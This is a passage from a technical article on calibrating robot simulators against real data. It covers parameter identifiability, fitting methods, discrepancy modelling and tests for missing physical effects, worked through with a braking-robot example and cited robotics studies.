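| The same, plus perfect knowledge of the body's motion | 7% | 16% | 38% |
| Distributions of joint readings | 8% | 8% | 19% |

The time shift was bound to hurt methods that compare data moment by moment. Real logs have such shifts too, so the test is reasonable, but a team with well-synchronized clocks should expect a smaller advantage over those methods.

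Dao and Fern recorded 64 four-second runs on the real robot, a Unitree Go2. They used the distributions to fit a small network that adds torque at the joints, because in simulation no setting of joint friction and inertia could imitate a spring tied to the leg. They also tried the method on a Go2 walking on its hind legs. When told to walk sideways in one direction, the robot drifted forward 1.2 metres in four seconds before retraining and 0.2 metres after. In one turning test, forward drift increased from zero to 0.25 metres. They measured these distances by hand, to within about 5 centimetres.

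A neural network can also learn the distance. In *DEAL* (2025), Xu, Fu and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that distinguishes real state transitions from simulated ones. A set of parameters scores well if the discriminator classifies its transitions as real. A search procedure called diffusion evolution then moves a population of candidates toward the high scorers by gradually removing noise from them. Xu and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks and two real machines, a cart that balances a pole and a Go2. They report more accurate and more stable fits than earlier methods when many parameters were unknown. Comparing transitions also keeps some of the time order that sorting discards. However, adversarial training of this general kind has a reputation for instability, so Dao and Fern prefer a fixed formula.

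A recording of the failure itself is often poor data for fitting. A falling robot can fall in many ways, and its policy has seldom trained in states it can't recover from, so its actions become erratic. Dao and Fern warn that the fitting procedure can then match the data with any parameters that make the simulated robot fall, however implausible. Adding more falls to the data doesn't solve this. For the robot Digit, they needed recordings of walking backward, but it fell before they could record any.

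### Parameters that the data cannot separate

Suppose the engineers now add a delay to the braking simulator and fit both the delay and the friction. The true values, a friction of 0.5 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, give a stopping distance of 3.55 metres, but so do a friction of 0.4 with a delay of 0.07 seconds and a friction of 0.6 with a delay of 0.28 seconds. The simulator can now represent the true values, but the engineers can't identify them from the stopping distance alone. As *Physical AI* puts it, nobody can reliably identify parameters that produce indistinguishable trajectories.

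A parameter is identifiable if changing it affects the data in a way that no combination of changes to the other parameters can reproduce. Identifiability depends on the experiment as well as the simulator. For instance, a block sliding to a stop on a level floor slows at a rate of $\mu g$, which doesn't depend on its mass, so the mass can't be estimated from recordings of the slide. It can be estimated if the experiment also records the block being pushed with a known force.

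Fisher information puts a number on this. For each measurement, the engineers work out how much it would change if each parameter changed slightly, and put these sensitivities into a vector $s_i$. With measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the information is

$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_i s_i s_i^{\top}$$

The inverse of $F$ gives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, a result called the Cramér-Rao bound. In the braking example, one more second of delay adds 5 metres to the stopping distance, and friction changes it by −5.1 metres per unit, so $s = (5, -5.1)$. Because $F$ is built from this one vector, it has no inverse, and the data put no limit on the error along one direction. A hundred identical stops multiply $F$ by 100, but it still has no inverse.

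Measuring the robot's speed over time instead would help. The record would show 0.2 seconds at a steady 5 metres per second before the robot began to slow, and the rate of slowing would give the friction separately. Engineers say an experiment excites a parameter when it makes the system move in a way that depends noticeably on that parameter.

Each extra parameter also requires more data. In *System Identification of Complex and Structured Systems*, Hjalmarsson (2009) shows that for linear systems, whose response doubles when the input doubles, the input energy needed to reach a given accuracy across all frequencies grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With a fixed limit on input power, a model of order 1,000 therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to estimate as a model of order 1.

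Estimating only what the application needs avoids this problem. Hjalmarsson gives the example of a system whose output is a weighted sum of its last $n$ inputs, where the user only wants to know the sum of the weights. Estimating that sum with a random input gives $n$ times the variance of estimating it with a constant input of the same power. A constant input can't identify the individual weights, but this user doesn't need them. It would be a bad choice for a robot whose policy sends rapidly changing commands, because the individual weights matter in that case.

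### Designing an experiment for a walking robot

Sobanbabu and colleagues apply these ideas to a Go2 carrying a 4.7-kilogram load, about a third of the robot's weight. Their method, SPI-Active, estimates the body's mass, center of mass and inertia, and how far each type of motor falls short of the torque it should deliver.

In the first stage, the robot performs motions that the engineers chose by hand, and the computer fits the parameters to them. In the second stage, Sobanbabu and colleagues search for motions that would reveal more about the parameters. A network trained to produce movements with high Fisher information might move the robot erratically, so they keep a walking policy that already works and search only over the commands they send it, such as speed and gait. They pick the commands that minimize the trace of $F^{-1}$, which is the sum of the lower limits on the variances of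 the parameter estimates. Calculating $F$ requires the true parameters, which are unknown, so they use the estimates from the first stage. If those estimates are poor, the commands they pick could be less informative.

The chosen commands made the robot move faster and pronk (jump off all four legs at once) more often. After fitting the simulator's parameters, the researchers trained new policies and ran them on the real robot. The table gives the error on each task, with the error of the policy trained in the uncorrected simulator set to 1.

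| Task | Wider randomization | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward 0.85 metres | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump while turning 135 degrees | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The tilt task shows why excitation matters. The first-stage fit barely helped, probably because the hand-chosen motions had hardly tilted the robot. In the forward jump, the designed commands also beat random ones in the second stage, so the gain didn't come only from having more data. On the G1, a humanoid, the researchers ran only the first stage, which cut the error by 13%. They say motions for humanoids are hard to design because humanoids have many joints and safety-critical dynamics.

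### Ways of finding the minimum

The oldest method, least squares, works when the equations are linear in the unknown parameters, as they are for the masses and inertias of a robot arm bolted to a table. If $\tau$ is the vector of the arm's joint torques, $\theta$ is the vector of unknown parameters, and $Y$ is a matrix calculated from the arm's recorded motion, then $\tau = Y\theta$ and the best estimate is $\hat\theta = (Y^\top Y)^{-1} Y^\top \tau$. This takes one calculation, with no search. As with Fisher information, the inverse doesn't exist if the parameters' effects can't be separated using the recorded motion. The method is hard to use on legged robots because their feet keep making and breaking contact, and many of these robots have no torque sensors.

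Derivative-free search chooses parameters using only the simulator's output, without computing gradients. A common method, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the best ones. Sobanbabu and colleagues use CMA-ES, as do Dao and Fern. It can handle collisions and noise, and the simulations can run in parallel, but the number of simulations it needs rises quickly as parameters are added.

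Training a network in advance can reduce the number of simulations needed to fit parameters. Allevato, Pryor and Thomaz (2020), in *Multiparameter Real-World System Identification Using Iterative Residual Tuning*, had two robot arms turn the knobs of a wooden labyrinth game while a marble rolled on its surface. Their simulator had five unknown parameters, including one for the control lag. They trained a network on 10,000 pairs of simulated runs with known parameters to estimate the difference in parameters from the difference in the marble's path. After five rounds of correction, the simulated marble tracked the real one with an error of about 4%.

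Differentiable simulation calculates how the error changes with each parameter, so a computer can adjust all the parameters at once to reduce the error. Kovalev and colleagues fitted their motor model this way. Contact makes this harder, because a foot that just misses the ground and one that just touches it produce very different motions. In Sobanbabu and colleagues' tests, a gradient method predicted the Go2's motion no better overall than the uncorrected simulator. That comparison is weak evidence against gradients in general, since the researchers fitted the parameters in one simulator and tested them in another.

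Bayesian methods return a distribution over parameters instead of a single best set. They start with a prior, which says how plausible each value was before the data, and multiply it by the probability of the data under that value:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Most robot simulators can't calculate $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)$ directly. Simulation-based inference instead runs the simulator with many parameter values and learns which values tend to produce data like the real data. For the braking robot with an unknown delay, it would find a long ridge of plausible pairs, from low friction with a short delay to high friction with a long one. Engineers could see from the ridge that they needed another experiment, or they could train a policy on pairs sampled along it.

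*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) points out that simulation-based inference typically assumes a simulator that can reproduce the real dynamics. If the simulator can't, the distribution can centre on a wrong value, and more data only make that value look more certain. For example, suppose the braking simulator with no delay is fitted to stopping distances that each have a measurement error of 5 centimetres. One run gives a friction of 0.36 with a standard deviation of about 0.005, and 25 runs reduce the standard deviation to 0.001. The true value of 0.5 was already 28 standard deviations away after the first run.

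### SimOpt and the repeated loop

The loop of training, real trials and refitting took its modern form in SimOpt, which Chebotar, Handa and colleagues ran on two robot arms in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018). Earlier projects had also alternated between fitting and training, but in one from 2013, a person had to pick the best simulator parameters. SimOpt automated that step and fitted the whole distribution of parameters used for domain randomization.

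After training policy $\pi_i$ on distribution $p_i$, the engineers run it a few times on the real robot. They then choose the next distribution by solving

$$\min_{p_{i+1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{i+1}}\big[\, d(\tau_\xi^{\text{sim}}, \tau^{\text{real}}) \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_{i+1} \,\|\, p_i) \le \epsilon$$

The constraint limits how far the distribution can move in one update, because the current policy trained on the old distribution and may behave unpredictably in a very different simulator. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two distributions differ.

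In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a tilted hole. Each round consisted of about seven minutes of training on 64 graphics processors, three real runs, and three updates with 9,600 simulated runs each. The robot missed the hole at first, but after two rounds it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the other task, a robot had to open a drawer, and it succeeded in all 20 trials after one round.

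Chebotar and colleagues couldn't measure one-step error because they couldn't track how the rope was bent, and so couldn't reset the simulator to match each recorded moment. Instead they let the policy control the simulated arm and compared only the arm's joints and the peg's position with the real recordings. In simulated tests, this still gave useful parameter updates when they left a relevant measurement, such as the cabinet's position, out of the comparison, because the policy's reactions depended on it.

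In the peg task, the effects of two parameters also partly cancel. The fitted distribution linked the arm's joint compliance to its joint damping, because a joint that gives too easily can behave much like a stiffer one if it also has more damping. A policy trained across such pairs may work well even if no single pair is right, so success at the task is weak evidence that the fitted values match the real arm.

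### Fitting from video

*VID2SID* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical search with a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each round runs the same command on a real robot and its simulator and films both. The model receives the two videos, the current parameters, the error and the history of earlier attempts. It describes what differs and proposes new values. In one round, it described a simulated finger as too slow and heavily damped and cut both friction and damping by more than 80%, which reduced the error from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels.

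They compared the method with five ordinary search methods on a cable-driven plastic finger and a soft silicone tentacle. Each method had ten rounds and three different starting points, and they measured its error on commands it hadn't used for fitting.

| Average error in pixels | *VID2SID* | Best other method | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger | 10.9 | 12.1 | 27.8 |
| Tentacle in air | 53.0 | 52.1 | 54.3 |
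| Tentacle in water | 73.3 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

On the finger, the model's results ranged from 4.9 to 19.5 pixels depending on the starting point, while the best other method stayed close to 12. With only three starting points, the difference in averages means little. On the tentacle, random guessing did almost as well as any other method.

The underwater test is the most informative for anyone correcting a simulator. All the methods started with the same body parameters and adjusted only the fluid's density and two drag coefficients, and their average errors were between 71.7 and 80.7 pixels. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the simplified drag model limited the accuracy, since it leaves out effects such as turbulence and swirling water. When very different search methods all stop improving at about the same error, a better search method probably won't help.

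The model did better when a second simulation replaced the real robot, which meant the true parameters were known. Its estimates came within 9% of them on average for the finger and 12% for the tentacle, while the other methods were off by 28% to 98%. Giving the model the videos improved results on the real finger but worsened them on the real tentacle, where the camera tracking was noisier. Letting it choose new motor commands in each round worsened results on both, perhaps because it then had to interpret a new motion and new parameters at the same time. Sobanbabu and colleagues avoid that problem by fitting once, designing the next experiment, and fitting again.

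### How many runs, which parameters, what bounds

There is no standard number of real runs. Chebotar and colleagues used three per round, and Dao and Fern used 64 short ones. The variety of the runs matters more than their number. A sensible plan is to repeat one run perhaps five times to see how much the results vary under the same conditions, then use the remaining runs to cover different speeds, loads and directions, including some near the failure that are still safe to run. Some conditions should be kept out of the fit and used for testing. Qiu and colleagues, for example, fitted the tentacle at one frequency and tested it at others.

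Real data can be much scarcer outside robotics. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrate a simulator of a process that cuts deep trenches in silicon. Each sample gives only a final depth and wall angle, which is like knowing only where a robot stopped. They fit one set of parameters across several trench widths and process lengths, so that a wrong value is less likely to fit all the data, and keep separate samples for testing.

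Engineers should measure whatever they can directly and keep those values fixed, as Allevato and colleagues did with the marble's mass and size. They can then vary the other parameters one at a time in the simulator and see how the runs change. If a parameter has no effect, they can't estimate it from these runs. If two parameters change the runs in the same way, they need another experiment or have to hold one of them fixed. They should also consider delays, even when nobody suspects them, because wrong values for friction, damping or motor strength can compensate for a missing delay.

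The form of a parameter also matters. Sobanbabu and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the Go2's simulated motors. Compared with leaving the motors uncorrected, letting each type of motor level off gradually at high torque cut the error in the forward jump by 45%, while scaling every torque by a fitted constant raised the error by 30%.

Bounds keep the search away from impossible values, such as a negative mass, and from starting points too far off for it to find good values. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, every method failed when the initial guess for the tentacle's stiffness was wrong by a factor of 100. Allevato and colleagues based each range on what they already knew. They used published values for rolling friction and the slowest expected control rate for the lag, which gave a lag range of 0 to 208 milliseconds. They also caution that a physics engine may need a friction value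 different from the real one to produce realistic motion, because of how it calculates contact.

Some methods use a softer limit, a penalty that grows as a parameter moves away from its initial guess. This makes the search more stable, but a parameter that the data can't determine will stay at the guess and look as if the data had confirmed it. Running the fit again from a different guess, with the penalty centred there, reveals such a parameter because its fitted value moves to the new guess.

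Tight parameter bounds from a separate measurement can also reveal a missing effect. Suppose the engineers drag the braking robot across the floor with its wheels locked, read the force from a gauge, and conclude that friction lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The simulator with no delay can then no longer be fitted with a friction of 0.36. Its best fit is at the lower bound of 0.45, and the simulated robot stops after 2.83 metres, 0.72 metres short of the real one.

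## Finding effects that the simulator does not contain

The braking simulator from the last section still leaves out brake delay. Its friction was fitted at 5 metres per second, so it has no error at that speed, but it is wrong at the other speeds the engineers try.

| Starting speed | Real stop | Simulated stop | Residual | Real distance divided by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.81 m | 0.57 m | +0.24 m | 0.40 s |
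| 5 m/s | 3.55 m | 3.55 m | 0 | 0.71 s |
| 10 m/s | 12.2 m | 14.2 m | −2.0 m | 1.22 s |

The residual changes sign as speed rises. A wrong friction coefficient alone can't cause this, because changing the friction lengthens or shortens every simulated stop by the same percentage. Fitting one friction value to all three stops gives 0.41 and leaves residuals of +0.31, +0.47 and −0.13 metres. If each measurement has an error of about 5 centimetres, the first two residuals are far too large to be noise, so the simulator is misspecified.

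The last column of the table helps to show what is missing. Dividing the real stopping distance by the speed gives

$$\frac{D}{v} = t_d + \frac{v}{2\mu g}$$

This is a straight line when plotted against speed. Its slope gives the true friction of 0.5, and it meets the vertical axis at 0.2 seconds, which is the missing delay. A simulator without a delay always gives a line through zero. With 5-centimetre errors, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.02 seconds, so three stops are enough to reveal the delay.

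The stopping distances alone can't prove that the missing effect is a braking delay. Suppose the brakes responded instantly but the floor had less grip at low speed, with $\mu(v) = 0.5v/(v + 0.98)$. From any starting speed, the robot would stop in the same distance as it would with the delay. A recording of speed over time would distinguish the two explanations, because a robot on the low-grip floor would start slowing at once and creep to a halt.

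### The discrepancy function

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave this kind of error its own term in the equation:

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is an observation, $x_i$ describes the conditions (the starting speed, for the braking robot), and $\eta$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$. The discrepancy function $\delta$ is the simulator's error that remains even with the best parameters, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. When the engineers repeat a run under the same conditions, the noise changes but the discrepancy stays the same.

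Nobody knows the shape of $\delta$ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and estimated the curve together with the parameters. One of their test cases was a release of radiation at Tomsk.

Leaving out the discrepancy $\delta$ can produce a wrong estimate with too little uncertainty. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed this in 2014 with an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work. Their simulator assumes that the work is $\beta x$. But friction wastes a growing share of the effort, so the machine actually delivers $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. The true $\beta$, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) lists the estimates that come from ignoring the discrepancy, with their standard deviations in brackets.

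| Range of effort | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

With 91 observations in the highest range, the estimate is 17 standard deviations from the truth. As with the braking robot's friction, more data reduce the estimate's uncertainty without correcting its error.

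Adding a Gaussian process for $\delta$ helps with some of this. The distribution for $\beta$ becomes much wider and no longer gets worse with more data, though it still misses 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become good and keep improving with more data. For example, when the data cover efforts from 0 to 4, the method predicts the work at an effort of 1.5 well, but more data from that range don't improve its prediction at 6.

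### Why data alone cannot separate the two

For any friction the engineers care to assume, some discrepancy function makes the braking simulator match reality exactly.

| Assumed friction | Discrepancy at 2 m/s | At 5 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | +0.24 m | 0 | −2.0 m |
| 0.50 | +0.40 m | +1.00 m | +2.00 m |
| 0.60 | +0.47 m | +1.42 m | +3.70 m |

Every row gives the same real stopping distances. Recording a million more stops would make the estimates of those distances more precise, but it would give no reason to favour one row over another.

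Only outside knowledge can do that. If an engineer knows that the missing effect is a delay, the discrepancy must be proportional to speed, and only the row for 0.50 fits. A prior that only makes small discrepancies more probable would shift the estimate toward 0.36. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that the prior on the discrepancy can keep affecting the parameter estimates however much data the engineers collect.

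For the imaginary machine, O'Hagan adds the knowledge that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort rises. He argues that better knowledge of this kind improves the chance of recovering the true parameter. Extrapolation requires even more knowledge, because the engineers then have to know how the discrepancy behaves where they have no data.

Measuring more quantities can also help, and *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends using several outputs or operating conditions. For the braking robot, timing the stop would be enough, because the simulated robot with a friction of 0.36 stops 0.2 seconds later than the real one.

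It may not be necessary to know the true friction. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) argues that researchers should often absorb missing details into a few effective parameters, even if these differ from directly measured values. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) offers some support from statistics, noting that the method predicts physical behaviour more reliably than it estimates parameters.

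An effective friction of 0.36 works as long as the robot only brakes from 5 metres per second. But a retrained policy may well drive faster, and *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) cautions against extrapolating from such estimates.

In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Given 91 readings taken early in the warming, a slightly wrong simulator predicted a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the real peak was 12.2.

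### Patterns in the residuals

Engineers seldom have a neat line to plot, so they look for patterns in the residuals that noise wouldn't produce. In *Identification, Model Validation and Control*, Ljung asks whether earlier residuals help predict later ones and whether the residuals contain traces of the input.

To answer the first, engineers correlate the residuals with themselves one step earlier, two steps earlier, and so on. If the residuals are pure noise, each correlation should be close to zero. For $N$ samples, about 95% of them should fall within

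$$\pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N}}$$

which for 400 samples is ±0.098. A single value just outside the band means little. Across 25 independent time shifts, the chance that at least one falls outside is about 72% even with a perfect simulator. Ljung therefore adds up the squared correlations and compares the total with a limit.

Correlation in time shows that the residuals have structure, but it doesn't show that the simulator is wrong. A two-second gust of wind also produces two seconds of similar residuals. Correlation with past commands is stronger evidence of a simulator error. If a robot repeatedly presses and releases its brakes, and the largest differences between real and simulated acceleration come in the 0.2 seconds after each command, that suggests a delay that the simulator lacks.

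Feedback complicates this test. If a policy steers against the wind, its commands depend on the wind, so they correlate with the residuals even if the simulator is right about everything except the wind. One remedy is to add a small random signal to the policy's commands and correlate the residuals with that signal alone.

Ljung also fits a second model that predicts the residuals from the input, and plots its response at each frequency with an uncertainty band. The original model is wrong at frequencies where the band excludes zero. This is more useful than a pass or fail result, because an error confined to fast vibrations may not matter for a slow robot.

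The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of test. Gu and Yan (2026) point out in *FoLaSim* that a tightly controlled robot arm follows its planned path almost regardless of the load it carries, because the controller increases the motor effort to compensate. In their analysis, the information that motion carries about the physics falls with the square of the controller's gain, so a gain ten times higher leaves a hundredth of it. The information in the motor effort instead levels off as the gain rises. On a real arm, they found that a payload's effect appeared in the motor effort and not in the motion. Engineers who compare only joint angles could therefore miss a wrong mass completely, so they should also record motor torque or current.

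A fitted parameter that varies when it should stay constant can also reveal a missing effect. If engineers fit the braking robot's friction separately at 2, 5 and 10 metres per second, they get 0.25, 0.36 and 0.42. The floor hasn't changed, so the simulator must be missing something that depends on speed.

This check needs enough data. In O'Hagan's table, 11 observations give 0.549 for the lowest range of effort and 0.533 for the highest, a difference well within the uncertainty. With 91 observations, the difference is almost four standard errors.

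An estimate stuck at the edge of its allowed range, as friction was at its bound of 0.45 in the last section, is another warning that the simulator may be missing an effect. The range may also be too narrow, so the engineers should widen it a little and check whether the new value is physically plausible.

An estimate can also fall well inside the parameter's range when the simulator is badly wrong. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) fitted a one-parameter noise model to data from a different process. The model's variance was always at least 1, but the expected variance of the data was about 0.0007, so no parameter value could match. One method's estimate settled on zero, the most sensible value available, while another's had several separate peaks and a third's piled up at the boundary. Good methods should roughly agree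 when the simulator is right, so comparing the results of two is an easy way to check it.

### Comparing whole recordings

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted simulator can produce data like the real data. Engineers draw parameter values from the fitted distribution, run the simulator with each one, and see whether the real result falls within the spread of simulated results. The simulator of the braking robot passes at 5 metres per second, but at 2 metres per second the real stopping distance exceeds the predicted 0.57 metres by almost five times the measurement error.

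Engineers can make a similar check before fitting anything. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests simulating across the whole range of allowed parameters and checking that the real data fall within the results. It warns that simple plots can miss subtler mismatches, as they would for the braking robot. If friction can be anything from 0.2 to 1, the simulator can produce both real stopping distances, 0.81 metres from 2 metres per second and 12.2 metres from 10 metres per second, so each looks fine on a histogram. But in the simulator, the stop from the higher speed is always 25 times as long as the stop from the lower speed, whatever the friction, while in reality it is 15 times as long.

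To catch this, the guide recommends training a density estimator, a network that learns which combinations of values the simulator tends to produce. If the real combination is far less likely than any of the simulated ones, the simulator is probably misspecified.

A classifier that separates real recordings from simulated ones, like the discriminator in *DEAL*, can also test whether the simulator reproduces real data. Engineers run it on recordings it wasn't trained on. Accuracy near 50% means that it can't tell the two kinds apart. High accuracy means that the simulated recordings differ from the real ones, but the difference may be trivial, such as rounding in the timestamps. Before concluding that the simulator's physics is wrong, engineers should remove such differences and check which measurements the classifier relies on.

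With few real runs, a permutation test is simpler. The engineers measure the difference between the real and simulated groups, then shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) used this test to compare how many goals the robot reached in 18 real and 18 simulated trials per policy, with 100,000 shuffles. The difference was significant for every policy. For whole trajectories, *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) lists several suitable distances, including maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many features.

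None of these tests shows what is wrong. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, come closer to identifying the problem by adding distortions to simulated data and training networks to recognize them. In one example, they tested for bumps of three widths at each of 100 positions in a noisy signal and added one overall test for each width, for a total of 303 tests. The individual tests can show where a distortion is, and the overall tests can detect many small distortions.

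A perfect simulator would still fail about 15 of 303 tests on average at the 5% level. Anau Montel and colleagues therefore run all the tests on many simulated datasets, record the most extreme result from each, and measure how often it is at least as extreme as the most extreme result from the real data. When they applied the method to the first detected gravitational wave, they found no significant problem with the model.

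A robotics team could use the same idea with distortions such as a late command, a steady sideways force or a sticking joint. The team would most easily find effects that resemble the distortions it had included.

Some newer methods can be used even when the simulator is wrong. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) offers a misspecification test and constructs valid confidence sets for the parameters that bring the simulator closest to reality. For the three braking distances, least squares puts the closest friction value at 0.41. A valid interval around 0.41 is an interval for this best-fitting value, which can differ from the actual friction.

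*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) observes that realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree. With enough data, a good test will reject all of them, so the result alone does not show whether the error matters. Engineers should decide before testing how large an error would change the policy's behaviour, and report the size of the discrepancy along with the test result.

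### Working out what is missing

Once the engineers know that a simulator lacks something, they can use sparse regression to find out what. They list candidate terms, such as speed, speed squared and a constant, fit the residuals with all of them, and drop the terms that contribute little. In the braking example, a term proportional to speed should remain. But extra terms nearly always reduce the error on the data used for fitting, and *Data assimilation and discrepancy modeling with shallow recurrent decoders* (2025) warns that a very low error often comes from including too many terms.

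Known physical laws can narrow the search for missing effects. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, start from equations that a correct simulator must satisfy, such as the fixed lengths of a pendulum's links or the conservation of its energy. They test each equation separately, so a violation shows which part of the physics is wrong. Then they change one parameter at a time to see whether it explains the violation. If none does, they report the violation as "not explicable as a parameter fault", which is the result when the equations of motion are missing a term.

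With no added sensor noise, this screening located all 15 planted faults. The second step identified the right parameter in all seven cases where a single parameter was wrong. Ordinary tests comparing the two sets of data detected every fault but could not locate them. An ordinary statistical test located faults almost as well when given the same list of equations, so most of the success came from the list. These experiments compared pieces of software with each other, and a real machine with friction and noisy sensors rarely fits equations so exactly.

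In *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes the missing mechanism. The agent starts with a physics engine that handles rigid objects but does not model glue, wind or boiling water. It replays recorded actions in the simulator and looks for results that no parameter setting can reproduce. For example, two glued blocks may come apart in one lift and hold together in another, even though they look the same both times. The agent can then add a hidden quantity, the time the blocks have been touching, and make them bond once that time passes a threshold.

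The agent solved all 25 runs across five simulated domains, while the three alternatives solved between 14 and 16. It did as well as a version that had the true physics from the start. On a real robot with a fan and two dominoes, it learned the wind and the dominoes' masses from two gusts. It then predicted that a domino would slide 10.1 centimetres, give or take 2.3, and the domino slid 9.9.

That is impressive for two gusts, but it was a single demonstration, and the agent received the scene's geometry in advance. A mechanism that fits a few recordings may still be wrong, like the odd floor in the braking example. Engineers should check its predictions against a new experiment before they trust it.

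### False alarms from drift, wear and repeated testing

A residual can appear because the robot has changed. Tyres wear, joints loosen and sensors drift. Suppose the braking robot's speed sensor starts to read 3% low. At a logged speed of 5 metres per second, the robot is travelling at about 5.15, and it takes 19 centimetres more to stop than before. That difference is nearly four times the measurement error, even though the floor and brakes have not changed.

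The best protection is to have the robot repeat the same standard movement about once a week, on the same floor and with the same load, even if nothing has failed. These reference runs help separate causes that look alike in ordinary logs.

| What the engineers see | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The residual grows from week to week in the reference run | Wear or sensor drift | Compare with a second sensor, inspect the part |
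| The residual depends on speed or load, and is the same every week | An effect that the simulator lacks | Vary that condition on purpose |
| The residual appears suddenly after a repair or update | A changed part or setting | Restore the old part or setting if possible |
| The residual disappears on fresh data | Chance | Keep monitoring |

Wear usually calls for new parameter values, and sensor drift usually calls for recalibration. Damage is harder to classify. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* retrains a robot's policy during operation only when a detector predicts that the policy is likely to fail, and its tests included a vehicle with a broken wheel axle on snow. Fitting a simulator to the broken vehicle makes sense if that vehicle has to drive back, but using the same simulator for the rest of the fleet would be a mistake.

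Repeated testing produces false alarms even when nothing has changed. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of going off at least once in a year. Engineers who monitor ten quantities this way can expect about 36 false alarms a year. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real problems. A simple compromise is to repeat the test on fresh data before changing the simulator. If the two tests are independent, the chance of a confirmed false alarm for each quantity falls to one in 10,000 on any day, or about 4% over a year. A drifting sensor will set off the second test too, so the reference run is still necessary.

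Robot logs also contain less information than the same number of independent samples would, because each residual resembles the one before. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with time, 400 samples estimate the average only about as precisely as 21 independent ones. A test that treats all 400 as independent will give far too many false alarms. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that cutting trajectories into blocks and treating the blocks as independent inflated the false-alarm rate, while comparing whole trajectories kept it at the intended level.

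### Effects that leave no residual

None of these tests can find an effect that does not show up in the data. For example, they cannot find the brake delay if the engineers recorded only stopping distances, all from a single speed.

Ljung gives a more dangerous example. A system has a slow response with a time constant of one second and a fast one of 0.05 seconds. A model with only the slow response fits the data from an ordinary experiment well and passes its validation tests. But when engineers use that model to design a much faster controller, the real system becomes unstable. Ljung concludes that the data contain no information about frequencies that the experiment didn't excite. This is a particular problem for correction rounds, because retraining can produce a faster policy that excites those frequencies.

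Engineers therefore have to search for missing effects. The easiest step is to test a wider range of conditions. With the same 5-centimetre error, two braking tests at 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second would measure the 0.2-second delay with a standard error of 0.07 seconds. Tests at 2 and 10 metres per second would reduce the standard error to 0.03 seconds. Engineers should also vary loads, surfaces, temperatures and battery levels, both separately and in combination, because some effects appear only when two conditions occur together. For example, a brake may fade only when it is hot and the robot is heavily loaded.

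The engineers can also choose experiments that are likely to prove the simulator wrong. In *EMPIRIC*, the agent simulates each possible experiment under many plausible parameter values and favours the experiments for which the predictions differ. On the real robot, it first aimed the fan at the domino whose movement was hardest to predict.

Running experiments where versions of the simulator disagree is an efficient way to resolve known uncertainties, but it can miss effects that every version leaves out. The versions may then agree on the same wrong answer, so the method won't select the experiment that would reveal the error. Some real trials should therefore test conditions where the predictions agree. Engineers can also train a policy to seek out the simulator's errors. On real hardware, this search needs limits on speed and force, because the simulator can't reliably predict which experiments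 are safe.

A simulator's prediction errors are useful even before anyone explains them. In one *EMPIRIC* domain, the agent had to release balloons without letting them burst on the ceiling. A version that ignored uncertainty acted on a prediction of 15 millimetres of clearance, although its earlier predictions had been off by more than that. The full version used its past errors as a safety margin and rejected a release that left too little room.

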